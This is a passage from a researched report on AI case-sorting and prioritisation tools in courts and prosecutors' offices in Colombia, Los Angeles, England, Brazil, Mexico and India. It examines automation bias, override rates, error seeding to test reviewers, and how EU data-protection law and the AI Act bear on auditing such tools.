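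The team then built an assistant using GPT-4.1, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 and has since surpassed. For each requirement, a reviewer saw a recommendation of "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", a short explanation, and quotations with links to the relevant pages. The team tested the assistant with 66 law students, who first received 80 minutes of training, and randomly chose which students had it. Each student reviewed 12 cases using the same checklist, with up to ten minutes per case.

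With the assistant, average accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, from about 88 to 94 per cent, and the time per requirement fell by about a quarter, or 13 seconds. The gains were largest where students had to search many pages for a specific fact. For example, errors about the balance the original lender had written off fell by 62 per cent.

Recall gives a better idea than accuracy of what the reviewers overlooked.

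| Requirement | Defects among the 204 reviews in each group | Found without the assistant | Found with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit for suing | 32 | 91% | 97% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 68% | 63% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Balance written off by the lender | 14 | 79% | 86% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 6 | 50% | 50% |

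Some students reviewed the same cases, and Worledge and colleagues warn that the changes in the first three rows come from only one or two cases each. Precision improved more consistently, rising on all five requirements. Students with the assistant raised fewer false alarms on four requirements, which accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. They raised slightly more on the fifth, whether the amount requested matched the complaint.

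The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant got right. These losses in accuracy were small and appeared across the requirements. Students also lost some accuracy by distrusting the assistant. On whether the amount requested matched the complaint, the assistant alone was right 93 per cent of the time and students using it 91 per cent. On the other six requirements, students with the assistant did slightly better than the assistant alone, although the study was too small to establish that the difference was real.

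These results come from favourable conditions. The students had more than twice the time court staff spend and worked for a single four-hour session, too short for habits to form. They were new to the work, so experienced staff might use the assistant better or worse. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

The checklist also made students consider every requirement in every case, so they still checked for defects the assistant had missed. The assistant can flag the cases most likely to contain errors, and a busy court might read only those. If it did, the assistant would be shortlisting cases for review, and the study's results would no longer apply.

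### Experiments with faulty advice

Worledge and colleagues cite other experiments, from 2021 and 2025, in which people accepted more wrong recommendations when the AI explained them, including one on how clinicians choose antidepressants. A fluent explanation can persuade readers without giving them anything to check. Research from 2024 and 2025 suggests that explanations can reduce over-reliance if they point to evidence people can verify, which is why the Los Angeles assistant shows linked quotations.

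PretorIA could do something similar by showing the sentence that triggered each label. An intern could then spot a wrongly attached label within seconds. But a missing label has no triggering sentence, so this would not help with case 9.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe two laboratory experiments from 2019 on predicting reoffending. In one, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases when they saw an algorithm's advice. In the other, Ben Green and Yiling Chen found that advice made participants' predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's, because participants often departed from advice they should have followed. Both experiments used simple risk scores, so they are poor guides to how people respond to a persuasive modern language model.

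Research on automation bias outside the courts suggests that workload affects how people respond to a computer's advice. Busy judges may rely on human advice too. A 1975 study of bail, also cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, found that judges claimed to weigh many factors but relied almost entirely on what prosecutors recommended.

People don't always become more over-reliant on a tool as they get used to it. After Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, the score's influence on judges declined over time. This eases the worry that judges will follow a score blindly, but a court that bought a good tool would not want its staff to gradually stop using it.

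### Can human oversight make a bad tool look safe?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies expect of them. He argued that the policies also give agencies and the public a false sense of security, which makes it easier to adopt flawed tools, and let agencies and vendors shift the blame for errors onto the employee who was supposed to catch them.

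Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review the justification and evidence before the agency could use the algorithm.

One reply is that Green is too pessimistic about people. The Dane County judge departed from the tool's advice in about a quarter of cases, and the Los Angeles students caught most of the assistant's errors. A second reply is that the alternative to an imperfectly supervised tool may be an overworked clerk with no software. The Los Angeles court had missed all six major defects in the sample of 92. Banning every tool whose errors reviewers sometimes miss could therefore leave more errors in place.

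These are good replies to the claim that oversight can't work, but they don't meet Green's demand for evidence. Before the court adopted the assistant, the Los Angeles team measured how reviewers responded to right and wrong advice, much as Green recommends. Dane County, however, extended its tool to everyone before it had the final results.

Green's worry about false security applies especially to shortlist-only review. A court can truthfully say that a judge decides every case she takes up, and the public may conclude that a person would notice if the software went wrong, but nobody was in a position to notice for case 9. Some laws require human oversight of court software, but a court might formally comply by having someone read only the shortlist.

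### From bail hearings to thousands of files

None of these experiments tested people who sort incoming files for a higher court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi excluded research on case classification from their review, so their finding of little over-reliance does not cover tools like PretorIA.

The kind of mistake also differs, because a reviewer in preselection would have to notice that something was missing, whereas one in Dane County had to resist a bad recommendation about a person in front of her. The Los Angeles study is closer to preselection, because an assistant that wrongly marks a requirement "Satisfied" fails to warn the reviewer of a defect. For preselection, the study mainly shows that people can still find such defects if they read every file and have to answer specific questions about it.

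At the Constitutional Court, reviewing 5,000 rulings at four minutes each would take 333 hours, or 42 people working an eight-hour day, and Los Angeles attorneys missed major defects at that pace. At ten minutes each, the students' limit, it would take about 104 people. An office with fewer staff has to skim or skip rulings, and skipping is easiest when software has already suggested which ones to read.

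Deserving cases are also far rarer in preselection than major defects were in the Los Angeles reviews, where 11 of 204, or about one in 19, had a defect that should have stopped a judgment. If deserving tutelas were as rare as the Constitutional Court's decisions were in 2019, about one in 1,500 would be deserving. An intern who read 21 rulings a day would see one about every 73 working days. It is hard to stay alert for something that rare, and after weeks of routine files an intern could reasonably come to believe that unlabelled rulings never matter.

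The questions are also harder. A reviewer can check a payment date against a quotation, but she can't use a quotation from the ruling to decide whether a village's objection to a water licence raises a new legal question. For that, she has to know the Court's case law.

Human review may work better in preselection than in the bail and debt cases. Staff who put a ruling forward don't decide the claim, so they are freer to include doubtful cases. PretorIA's labels, at least in their 2020 form, made no recommendation about whether to select a case, so a reader had no explicit advice to defer to. The findings from bail and debt cases therefore offer some support for output-first review if staff really do read everything, but none for shortlist-only review, because neither study hid cases from reviewers.

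### What an override rate can show

An override rate is the share of the tool's suggestions that reviewers reject. A court can easily calculate it from its own records, but on its own it is weak evidence of whether staff are paying attention.

Suppose the software puts forward 1,000 rulings and the reviewer rejects 30 of them, all correctly. Her override rate is 3 per cent. Two very different situations would produce it:

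| | Good tool, careful reviewer | Poor tool, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rulings that should not be on the list | 33 | 200 |
| Share of these that the reviewer catches | 90% | 15% |
| Rulings rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Bad suggestions that get through | 3 | 170 |

The court can tell a careful reviewer from an inattentive one by seeding errors. It adds, say, 40 rulings that clearly don't belong on the list and counts how many the reviewer rejects. A careful reviewer who catches 90% of errors would reject about 36, and an inattentive one who catches 15% would reject about 6. Even with only 40 seeded errors, a gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. The court can also use the catch rate to roughly estimate how many errors the tool made. If the reviewer rejects 30 of the tool's own selections, the estimate is about 33 errors for the careful reviewer (30 / 0.9) and 200 for the inattentive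 one (30 / 0.15). This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as the seeded ones and that the reviewer never rejects a ruling that belongs on the list.

A high override rate is also hard to interpret. The tool may be poor, or the reviewer may distrust good advice or apply different standards. In the Texas bail data studied by Manchanda and colleagues, two of the magistrates disagreed in 94 per cent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. A tool that matched one of them perfectly in those cases would look almost useless if it were judged by how often the other overrode it.

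Overrides can also add errors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe research on 62 judges, some of whom did better than the algorithm when they overrode it, apparently because they paid attention to aggravating circumstances and violent charges. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although that was a weak sign of future misconduct. In Virginia, judges departed from the algorithm's advice by giving Black defendants longer sentences. A court that counted only the number of overrides could not tell whether judges were correcting the algorithm's mistakes or adding their own.

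The Dane County figures show why a comparison group helps. The judge's decisions differed from the tool's recommendation in 24.5 per cent of cases when the judge could see it and in 30.1 per cent when it was hidden. Without the second figure, people could cite the first as evidence that the judge decided independently, or cite the 75.5 per cent agreement as evidence that the judge deferred to the tool. File-first review provides a similar comparison for each ruling, because the reviewer records her view before she sees the output.

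The override rate also doesn't measure missed cases, because it counts only the tool's suggestions. If reviewers see only the shortlist, the rate could be ideal even when the software has left out half the rulings that belonged on it.

Seeding can test for this too, but the planted errors have to be rulings the tool appears to have missed. The court takes copies of rulings that deserve attention, removes their labels or moves them down the ranking, and counts how many the staff still put forward. Under shortlist-only review, the count would be zero, so the court wouldn't need to run the test. Under output-first review, the count would show whether staff read the unlabelled rulings.

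## Which other justice systems use such tools, and who checks them?

The best-documented sorting tools outside Colombia mostly affect which cases go first, so their errors usually cause delays. An English defendant whose case the software overlooks will still have a trial and can ask when it will be. The prisoner in case 9, by contrast, loses his last chance of a review when Colombia's Constitutional Court excludes his file. But delay can also do serious harm, and outsiders have little access to the records that would show whether a tool caused it.

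### England and Wales

The Crown Court, which tries the more serious crimes in England and Wales, had a record backlog of more than 80,000 cases earlier in 2026, up from 38,108 in 2019, according to LBC's *AI assistants to be rolled out to Crown Courts*. About 2,600 trials had no date before 2028. Judges are responsible for listing, which means assigning cases dates and courtrooms, with help from court staff called listing officers. Ministers say courts still do this with pen and paper or basic spreadsheets.

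HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS), the government agency that runs the courts, planned a trial of a listing assistant called J-AI. According to Computer Weekly's *Deputy prime minister vows to reform justice system with AI*, J-AI helps with scheduling and processes case data so that judges can flag cases that may need court action to progress. It builds on technology that the National Health Service uses to cut waiting times.

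Other official accounts don't use the name J-AI but very probably describe the same project. They mention several different tasks:

- **Estimating length.** In a statement of 24 February, UK Parliament's *Court Modernisation* (2026), the Ministry of Justice announced pilots at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts. The tool would give listing officers better information about how long cases are likely to take.
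- **Predicting problems.** Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, hopes that software can predict which trials will overrun or be ineffective, the Law Gazette reports. In the longer term, it might also identify cases that deserve priority.
- **Finding and grouping cases.** Judges plan to use a tool that identifies trial-ready cases and groups similar hearings, according to a government press release of June 2026, *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*.

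A wrong list of trial-ready cases is harder to detect than a wrong estimate of trial length. If a tool predicts three days and the trial takes five, the next trial may lose its slot, but anyone with the records can see the error. Now suppose 60 of 100 waiting cases are ready for trial. The tool flags 40, the court lists them all, and 36 go ahead. Staff would see that 90 per cent of the flagged cases were ready. But the tool has missed 24 ready cases, so its recall, the share of ready cases it found, is only 60 per cent. Nobody can observe whether those 24 trials would have gone ahead, because they were never given dates. The people in those cases may complain about the delay, but tens of thousands of others are waiting too, so they have no reason to suspect the software.

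The planned evaluation might not find those 24 cases either. In *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*, a written answer to Parliament, the courts minister, Sarah Sackman (2026), listed four criteria for the pilot: whether the tool reduces administrative work, makes listing more timely and consistent, affects listing accuracy and rework, and improves the use of court capacity. HMCTS will also ask staff and judges whether the tool is usable and whether they trust it. "Listing accuracy" could cover ready cases that the tool failed to flag, but only if the evaluators look for them. The other measures could all improve even if the tool kept missing these cases, because a court with 80,000 waiting cases can fill its courtrooms without them.

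The findings will inform the decision on wider use, but Sackman did not commit to publishing them. If the project goes ahead, HMCTS will design a further evaluation to government research standards, and she expects that evaluation to be public. The evidence for going ahead may therefore stay private. In a second answer the same day, Sackman promised that any work to scale up the tools would include processes for identifying, challenging and correcting errors. She said these would follow the agency's principles for responsible AI, which HMCTS (2026) summarises for its staff in words such as "fair", "reliable", "explainable" and "accountable". An evaluator could not work out from principles this general how many missed cases would be too many.

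#### The Leveson review and the new listing rules

Sir Brian Leveson, who reviewed the criminal courts for the government, wanted judges to set a national framework for listing cases. His recommendation 92, which appears in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026), called for a definitive list of the factors that matter in listing and an objective weight for each, in a form that could readily become a digital tool. Two further recommendations encouraged the use of new technology, particularly AI, in scheduling.

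A published list of weights would require a predictive tool to apply priorities that judges had chosen, rather than simply copy old listing decisions, some of which may reflect the habits of overloaded courts. An auditor could also work out a case's score by hand and compare it with the tool's ranking.

The judges responded with a Practice Direction, in force from 1 October 2026, whose core principle is the human impact of delay. Their response doesn't mention weights. Leaving them out may be sensible, since it is hard to quantify what a year's wait does to a frightened witness. But without weights, two auditors could disagree about whether the tool had ranked a case correctly.

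Some of the new rules are specific enough to test. Vulnerable witnesses can sometimes have their cross-examination recorded before the trial, and courts must not give a case lower priority just because of the recording. Software trained on past listings might still lower the priority of these cases if courts used to treat them as less pressing. An auditor could give the tool two versions of a case that differ only in whether the cross-examination has been recorded, and compare the results.

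The Practice Direction also requires court staff, prosecutors and the unit that looks after witnesses to meet three weeks before each trial week and consider whether the listed trials are ready. They must take account of anything the defence has submitted. The meeting should catch cases that the tool wrongly marked as trial-ready. It would miss the 24 ready cases in the example because staff, like a judge who reads only a shortlist, review only the trials already listed for that week.

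#### Does the position statement allow for an outside audit?

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 9 October 2026. It covers the adoption, oversight and review of AI tools that judges use or that others use on their behalf. J-AI should fall within it, because listing is a judicial function.

A central steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, Sir Colin Birss, will assess legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues before a new product or use can proceed, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The group is "the sole route for oversight" of the development, piloting and deployment of AI tools, according to wording quoted in Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026). It also provides a route for escalating concerns.

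Neither account mentions an outside audit, and a "sole route" doesn't obviously allow for one. The judges' group could still invite an auditor, and a position statement can't cancel powers that legislation gives to other bodies. But an outsider who wanted to examine J-AI's records would apparently have to ask the judges' group.

The statement also requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. A judge could comply by checking only the cases that a tool lists as ready for trial, because the cases it leaves out are not outputs. It is unclear whether the steering group has looked at J-AI. The pilots that Scottish Legal News describes include transcription, redaction, chronologies and administrative tasks, but not listing.

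Computer Weekly describes the Ministry of Justice's own AI steering group as a body of senior leaders from across the department, including HMCTS. Oversight is therefore split between those developing the tool and those who will use it. Members of Parliament can question ministers, as they did about the pilot, but the answers cannot replace checking a sample of cases.

The Law Society, which represents solicitors, has asked the government to publish the results of AI trials in the Crown Court. Experience elsewhere in British justice suggests that publication won't be automatic. Holli Sargeant of the University of Cambridge found 45 AI tools in use or development across civil and family justice and advice services, only seven of which had a public evaluation, according to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI rollout in UK justice system is outpacing scrutiny, new report warns*. The count excludes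 J-AI, which is for criminal courts, because the review behind it, the Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice*, covers administrative, civil and family justice.

### Brazil

Brazil's Supreme Court has a closer parallel to PretorIA. The court hears an "extraordinary appeal" only if it raises a question of "general repercussion", meaning one that matters beyond the parties. The court gives each such question a numbered theme. When a new appeal raises a question that already has a theme, the court can send the appeal back to the lower court, which applies the Supreme Court's answer or waits for it.

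VICTOR, which the court announced in 2018 and developed with the University of Brasília, uses machine learning to match appeals to these themes. Like PretorIA, it attaches labels, but the main danger is a wrong label that sends a case away, whereas in PretorIA it is a missing label that hides a case from a search. Suppose a Brazilian village objected to a new kind of water licence, as in case 5, and VICTOR matched its appeal to an old theme about water bills. If staff accepted that suggestion, the appeal could go back as a repeat of a question the court had already answered. A missing theme would do less harm, because somebody would still have to deal with the appeal.

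An auditor should therefore start with the appeals that were sent back and check whether their themes were correct, which is much easier than looking for rare missed cases among everything the court received. The Supreme Court has since added VitórIA, which groups similar cases. An audit of it would need to look for unusual cases placed in routine groups.

The National Council of Justice, which oversees the administration of Brazil's courts, adopted Resolution 615 on AI in March 2025. The resolution bans some uses as excessively risky and divides the rest into high and low risk. Courts must register their systems on a national platform called Sinapses, and high-risk systems require regular audits and continuous monitoring. These duties are more definite than anything in the English position statement. But software that classifies and groups cases under human supervision appears to count as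 low risk, which brings lighter duties. The lighter duties make much less sense if staff accept the software's labels in bulk instead of checking each one.

The council also can't impose Resolution 615 on the Supreme Court, which uses VICTOR, because the court held in 2005 that the council has no authority over it. It is not clear how often VICTOR's themes are wrong in daily use, or how consistently other Brazilian courts carry out the monitoring and audits.

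### Mexico

The ranking tool in Zacatecas has the most detailed published testing of these systems, although it serves prosecutors rather than judges and was tested on historical data. In August 2024, the state prosecutor's office had more than 234,000 investigation files in its database, roughly 55,000 of them still open from previous years. In an average month, the office registers 1,831 new cases, closes 746 and resolves 217 by alternative means, so the backlog grows by nearly 870 cases.

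The model uses information that staff enter in the database, such as the type of crime, arrests, transfers between units and the time since the last activity, as well as the workload and closure record of the prosecutor in charge. It doesn't read the evidence, which is in paper files. For each test date in 2023 and 2024, Sobrino and colleagues trained the model only on data available by then. They had it rank the intake unit's open files, then counted how many of the top 300 left the unit within six months.

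| Way of choosing 300 files | Average precision | Files that left within six months |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.735 | About 220 |
| Logistic regression | 0.618 | About 185 |
| Random choice | 0.258 | About 77 |
| Past closure rate for the type of crime | 0.253 | About 76 |

A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, each sorting files by a series of simple questions. It did nearly three times as well as chance, while the type of crime alone was no help. Its precision stayed stable when the team added data up to January 2025. The same approach worked much less well in the unit for crimes without an identified suspect, where few files close quickly and the models did only slightly better than past closure rates alone.

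#### Why hard cases may wait

The best predictor was how many times in the past year a transfer between units had created a new entry for the file, so the model mainly finds files that are already moving. Some of the 220 successes may also have been transfers to another unit that left the complaint unresolved.

In an invented example, a model ranks two complaints. One is about a stolen bicycle. Staff have transferred the file twice this year and have nearly finished with it. The other is about an assault whose only witness has moved away. Nobody has worked on it for eight months, because tracing a witness takes time. The model puts the bicycle complaint near the top and the assault near the bottom. If staff spend the week working from the top of the list, nobody looks for the witness. By the following week the assault file has been idle longer, which can push it further down. When the team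 later retrains the model, the new data again show that files like this one rarely close.

Measuring the tool's precision would not reveal this problem. Precision might even rise, because staff attention helps the listed files close, and the higher score would then partly measure how closely the office followed the list.

Sobrino and colleagues acknowledge that the model may favour types of case, places or procedures that have moved quickly in the past. Prosecutors keep full discretion over which files to work on, and the list doesn't change who handles a case. These safeguards are useful if staff have time for files outside the list, but they may not, because the backlog is growing every month.

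#### Files past the legal time limit

The system's second list contains the roughly 1,000 files least likely to leave the unit, and the system flags any of these that may have passed the time limit for prosecution. For most offences that carry a prison sentence, the limit in Zacatecas is the midpoint between the shortest and longest possible sentence, but never less than three years. An offence punishable by two to eight years would have a limit of five years.

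The database doesn't record enough to apply this rule exactly. It has 183 categories of crime, and a category such as theft includes several offences with different sentences. It also doesn't show when the legal clock started or which procedural steps interrupted it. The team therefore counted from the date the file was opened and tried three versions of the limit for each category:

| Time limit used for each category | Files flagged among the 1,000 |
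|---|---|
| Shortest | 652 |
| Average | 319 |
| Longest | 110 |

The proportion of files flagged ranges from 11 to 65 per cent, depending on an assumption that nobody can check from the database. Sobrino and colleagues stress that the flag is a reason for a lawyer to open the file, not a finding that the case has expired. A busy office that treated it as a finding could close complaints it still had time to pursue.

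How much the ranking helps to find expired files depends on which of two comparison figures is correct. Sobrino and colleagues write that a dummy model, which ranks at random, flagged 230 files under the average limit, but two of their tables show 51. The lower figure is probably correct because it appears in both tables, and it would mean the random forest found about six times as many files as the dummy model. If the higher figure were correct, the random forest would have found only 1.4 times as many.

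The office could also apply the time limits to every open file without any prediction. Under the present design, a file that has passed its limit gets no flag if the model ranks it just above the bottom 1,000. A warning six months before the limit would help a victim far more than a flag after it.

#### The planned trial

Sobrino and colleagues plan to test the list in a randomised trial. Each week for six weeks, they will take the 600 highest-ranked files, mark 300 at random for priority and leave the other 300 in the normal workflow. They will then follow about 3,600 files for six months. This should show whether priority makes a file more likely to close.

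The trial may not show whether the office closes more files overall. Suppose that without the list, prosecutors would close 220 files in each group of 300. With it, they close 240 of the marked files and 200 of the others, because they spend time on the marked files that they would have spent on the others. The trial would show a difference of 40 files, although the total was still 440. It wouldn't show time taken from the assault case, because that file was never among the 600. To measure the harm to hard cases, the team would have to follow lower-ranked files too.

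For the time-limit flags, the team will record what prosecutors do with each file, how long they take, and how often they confirm that the limit has passed. An outside auditor would find that record valuable, but there is no sign that one has access. Mexican law prevents the team from publishing the case data, and researchers can ask only for aggregate results and technical details. Three of the ten co-authors work for the prosecutor's office, including its head. The published checks include unusually frank descriptions of the tool's weaknesses, but they come from the people who built it and the office that would use it.

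### India

India has proposed detailed rules for court AI, although no Indian sorting tool is as well documented as the one in Zacatecas. On 3 June 2026 the Supreme Court's AI committee published draft regulations and gave the public until 20 June to comment, according to Mondaq's *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence*. They would apply to the Supreme Court, high courts, lower courts and tribunals. It is unclear whether they have taken effect.

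Financial Express' *Supreme Court moves to ringfence justice from AI risks* explains that courts could use AI to schedule hearings, prioritise the docket and prepare cause lists (lists of the cases each court will hear). They could not use it to decide cases or to score anyone's risk of fleeing or reoffending. Mondaq reports that Indian courts already use tools to manage cause lists. Business Standard's *Smart Courts* names Supace and Suvas, but these help with legal research and translation, so they are not selection tools. Business Standard suggests that sorting software would be useful because the Supreme Court's registry has recently listed similar cases before different benches.

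Each court would have to keep a register of its approved systems, their suppliers, audit findings and incidents. Special secretariats would keep databases of malfunctions, bias and security breaches. A permanent body at the Supreme Court would oversee all this. Its members would be judges, government representatives, lawyers, academics and technical experts, but because the body would belong to the Supreme Court, it would not be an outside auditor of that court's own tools.

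Incident databases also depend on someone noticing an incident. If software puts an urgent case far down the docket, staff would see no malfunction. The register's audit findings could reveal such errors if auditors sampled low-ranked cases, but it is unclear whether the draft requires them to.

Mondaq criticises the draft for saying that humans must stay in charge without setting out how courts should prevent automation bias. The draft also makes adopting AI the default, so a court would have to justify refusing or restricting it. Ben Green's proposal for government algorithms would instead require an agency to justify using one.

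### The systems compared

| System | Effect on a case | Stage | Published accuracy | Who reviews the output | Outside inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J-AI, England and Wales | Flags, groups and helps to schedule it | Pilot announced in two Crown Courts in February 2026 | None found | Judges and listing officers | None provided for; the judges' steering group is the "sole route for oversight" |
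| VICTOR, Brazil | Matches an appeal to an existing theme | Announced in 2018; current extent of use unclear | No error rate for daily use established | Supreme Court staff and judges | The National Council of Justice has no authority over the court |
| Zacatecas model, Mexico | Ranks a prosecutor's file by its chance of leaving the unit; flags possible expiry | Tested on historical data; randomised trial planned | Precision of 0.74 for the top 300 | Prosecutors and their staff | Aggregate results on request; no outside audit found |
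| Tools under India's draft rules | May schedule or prioritise it | Rules in draft in June 2026 | None found for a sorting tool | Judges and court staff | Oversight body at the Supreme Court, with some outside members |

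## Can an outside body audit a court without directing it?

Courts have good reason to be wary of outside auditors. A government that could influence which cases a constitutional court hears could keep challenges to its own policies off the docket, so it wouldn't need to influence the judgments. A justice ministry that tested the court's selection software and paid for the repairs would come close to having that influence.

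A court that audits only itself has a conflict of interest. At Colombia's Constitutional Court, the team that maintains PretorIA also checks whether the tool's labels are right. If the team found that the tool had hidden hundreds of prisoners' claims, it would have to report its own mistake to judges who might prefer not to publish it. There is no sign that this has happened, but outsiders could not tell if it had.

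In a report for the United Nations (2025), Margaret Satterthwaite, the Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues that the judicial branch must be responsible for adopting any innovation that might affect judges' decisions. She also wants judges to be able to consult technologists, lawyers and the public about which AI systems to adopt, if any. Her argument is about who chooses the tool, and a court can choose its own tool while letting somebody else measure how many cases it misses.

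A possible compromise is to give auditors the tool's records and a sample of files, but no power to order the court to select a case.

### Measuring without steering

Suppose an auditor's readers examine 300 excluded rulings and find that case 9, the prisoner's dialysis claim that looked like a dispute over vans, met the court's criteria. The auditor searches for similar rulings, finds five more, and reports that the tool misses refusals of treatment when the lower court describes them as transport problems. The court can fix the rule or explain why it won't. The selecting judges may still turn down all six cases without giving reasons.

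Even without giving orders, the auditor would have some influence over which cases the court selects, because the audit's result depends on what counts as a missed case. Suppose one group of readers looks for new legal questions and finds two misses among the 300 rulings. Another group thinks the court should hear more disputes about health insurers and finds 20. The tool's miss rate is then either 0.7 or 6.7 per cent. A court that wanted a better score from the second group could start selecting more insurance cases.

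The court should therefore set the criteria before the audit, and the auditor should apply them even if it disagrees with them. But the audit can't then reveal faults in the criteria themselves, so lawyers and academics would have to raise those separately.

A government annoyed by a ruling could demand an audit the following week, so it is safer to fix audit dates and budgets years ahead.

Deciding what to do about the missed cases an audit finds is also hard. Giving the judges a list of six claimants comes close to lobbying for them, but keeping the list secret leaves those claimants without a review. In Colombia, the auditor could leave the choice to an official with the power of insistence, but would have to read the sample almost immediately to meet the 15-day deadline.

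Under this compromise, the court could ignore the auditor's report. Requiring a public reply would help, because a court that left a fault in place would have to admit in writing that it knew about it. That is much weaker than an order, but an auditor who could issue orders would be helping to run the court.

The Open Government Partnership (2025), an alliance of governments and civil society groups, recommends a well-resourced independent body that would monitor the results of AI tools in justice, hear complaints, investigate unfair decisions and refer cases for legal action. Monitoring results is compatible with judicial independence, but investigating a judge's decision not to select a particular case would be much harder to defend, because the body would be acting as a court of appeal.

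### When is a court acting in its judicial capacity?

European data protection law already distinguishes supervising a court from interfering with it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), each EU member state has an independent authority that supervises how organisations handle personal data. Article 55(3) prevents that authority from supervising courts "acting in their judicial capacity". The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much that phrase covers in *X, Z v Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens* (2022, case C-245/20).

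In October 2018, a journalist at a hearing of the Dutch Council of State had copies of case documents that contained the name and address of one party's representative and the party's national identification number. The Council routinely lent such copies to journalists for the day of a hearing. The party and his representative asked the Dutch data protection authority to take enforcement measures, but it replied that it had no jurisdiction. A Dutch court then asked the Court of Justice whether lending documents to the press was a judicial activity.

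The Court of Justice held that handing out the copies was judicial, even though the Council's communication department had done it and it looks more like public relations. The Court reasoned that judicial independence involves more than freedom to decide a given case. The exclusion therefore covers any handling of data in the course of judicial activity if outside supervision would be likely, "directly or indirectly", to influence the judges' independence or weigh on their decisions.

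If lending documents to journalists counts as judicial, choosing which claims a court will hear almost certainly does too. So a data protection authority in the EU probably couldn't supervise how a court there used personal data to select cases, or the labelling that supported the selection. It is less certain whether scheduling counts as judicial, because a timetable may depend only on which courtrooms are free or may reflect a judge's view of which cases are urgent.

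The ruling still allows some supervision of courts. One of the complainants argued that Article 55(3) of the GDPR was invalid because it didn't oblige states to supervise courts in some other way. The Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the rule excludes only supervision by an external authority. Recital 20, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, allows states to assign supervision to specific bodies within the judicial system.

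The Netherlands already had such a body, a commission that its highest administrative courts had created in 2018 to advise them on data protection complaints. The data protection authority forwarded the two men's complaint to the commission, which passed it to the president of the Council's judicial division. He consulted the commission and then issued a new policy on access to court files. This check inside the judiciary led a top court to revise its practice, although the president who made the decision headed the division that the men had complained about.

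C-245/20 concerned a regulator that the complainants had asked to take enforcement measures, so it doesn't settle whether an auditor who could only measure and report would also threaten judicial independence. A court could argue that it would, because the words "directly or indirectly" are broad and a damaging report might put pressure on judges. The best reply is that an auditor who applies the court's own criteria and has no say over any case puts little pressure on anyone's judgment.

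### Which selection tools would the EU's AI Act cover?

The EU's 2024 AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems. Under point 8(a) of Annex III, these include AI intended to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and the law, or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively.

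Recital 61 of the Act, as reproduced by the data protection firm DATUREX, adds that the final decision must remain a human activity. That wouldn't protect the prisoner in case 9, whose file may never reach a judge. The recital also excludes purely ancillary administrative work that doesn't affect the administration of justice in individual cases, such as removing names from judgments.

Some tools within Annex III escape the high-risk category because they pose no significant risk of harm, for example because they don't materially influence the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's *Article 6* page lists four kinds of task that qualify:

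- a narrow procedural task;
- improving work that a person has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews the result;
- preparing for an assessment that the Act treats as high-risk.

None of these exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The provider, which may be a company or a court that develops its own software, decides whether its system qualifies for one. The provider must document its reasons before the system goes into service and register the system in an EU database.

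The European Commission was supposed to explain these rules by 2 February 2026, but its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) went out for consultation only in May. Its examples for courts, on the *Administration of justice and democratic processes* page, include labelling and case assignment but not ranking. The table applies them to three kinds of selection tool.

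| Tool | Closest example from the Commission | Probable status |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller that tags claims as "health" or "pensions" | Software that sorts incoming claims by type of case | Within Annex III, but exempt |
| Ranker that orders claims by how well they meet the court's criteria | Software that recommends whether a claim is admissible | High-risk, though no example covers ranking directly |
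| Scheduler that sets dates by expected length and free courtrooms | Software that assigns cases to judges by specialisation, workload and holidays | Outside Annex III |

The law firm Freshfields also lists classifying documents as a narrow procedural task. A document-labelling tool that also recommended whether to admit a claim would lose its exemption, even if court staff reviewed the recommendation, unless the tool made only technical checks.

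Software like PretorIA might not count as AI under the Act. The European Commission warns on its page *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* that not every automated decision-making system does. But software that uses hand-written rules could still count, because a list of AI types that the EU added to the Act in 2026 includes "expert and knowledge-based systems".

Software that orders claims by filing date does clerical work. But if it ranks them by urgency or by how clearly they contradict precedent, it assesses their substance and affects which ones the judge has time to reach. The Commission denies the exemption to admissibility recommendations because they involve a substantive assessment and come close to the final decision, and both reasons apply to this kind of ranking.

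A provider could reply that the ranking only prepares for the judges' own choice. This is reasonable if the judges have time to read the whole list, but it fails if the software withholds the claims at the bottom. A ranker that scored each claimant's vulnerability might also count as profiling, which would rule out an exemption.

Case-assignment software is outside Annex III because the Commission regards assigning cases as ancillary administration. This could change if the software also judged whether the court had jurisdiction, whether to hold a public hearing, or whether a case needed one judge or a panel. A scheduler that predicted which trials were ready, like the tool planned for English courts, would be harder to classify. Its classification might depend on whether it checked for missing documents or assessed the strength of the evidence.

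The European Commission treats software that only groups claims with recurring facts similarly to labelling software. But if the same product also finds similar past decisions and suggests text for the new decision, the Commission assesses the whole product as high-risk.

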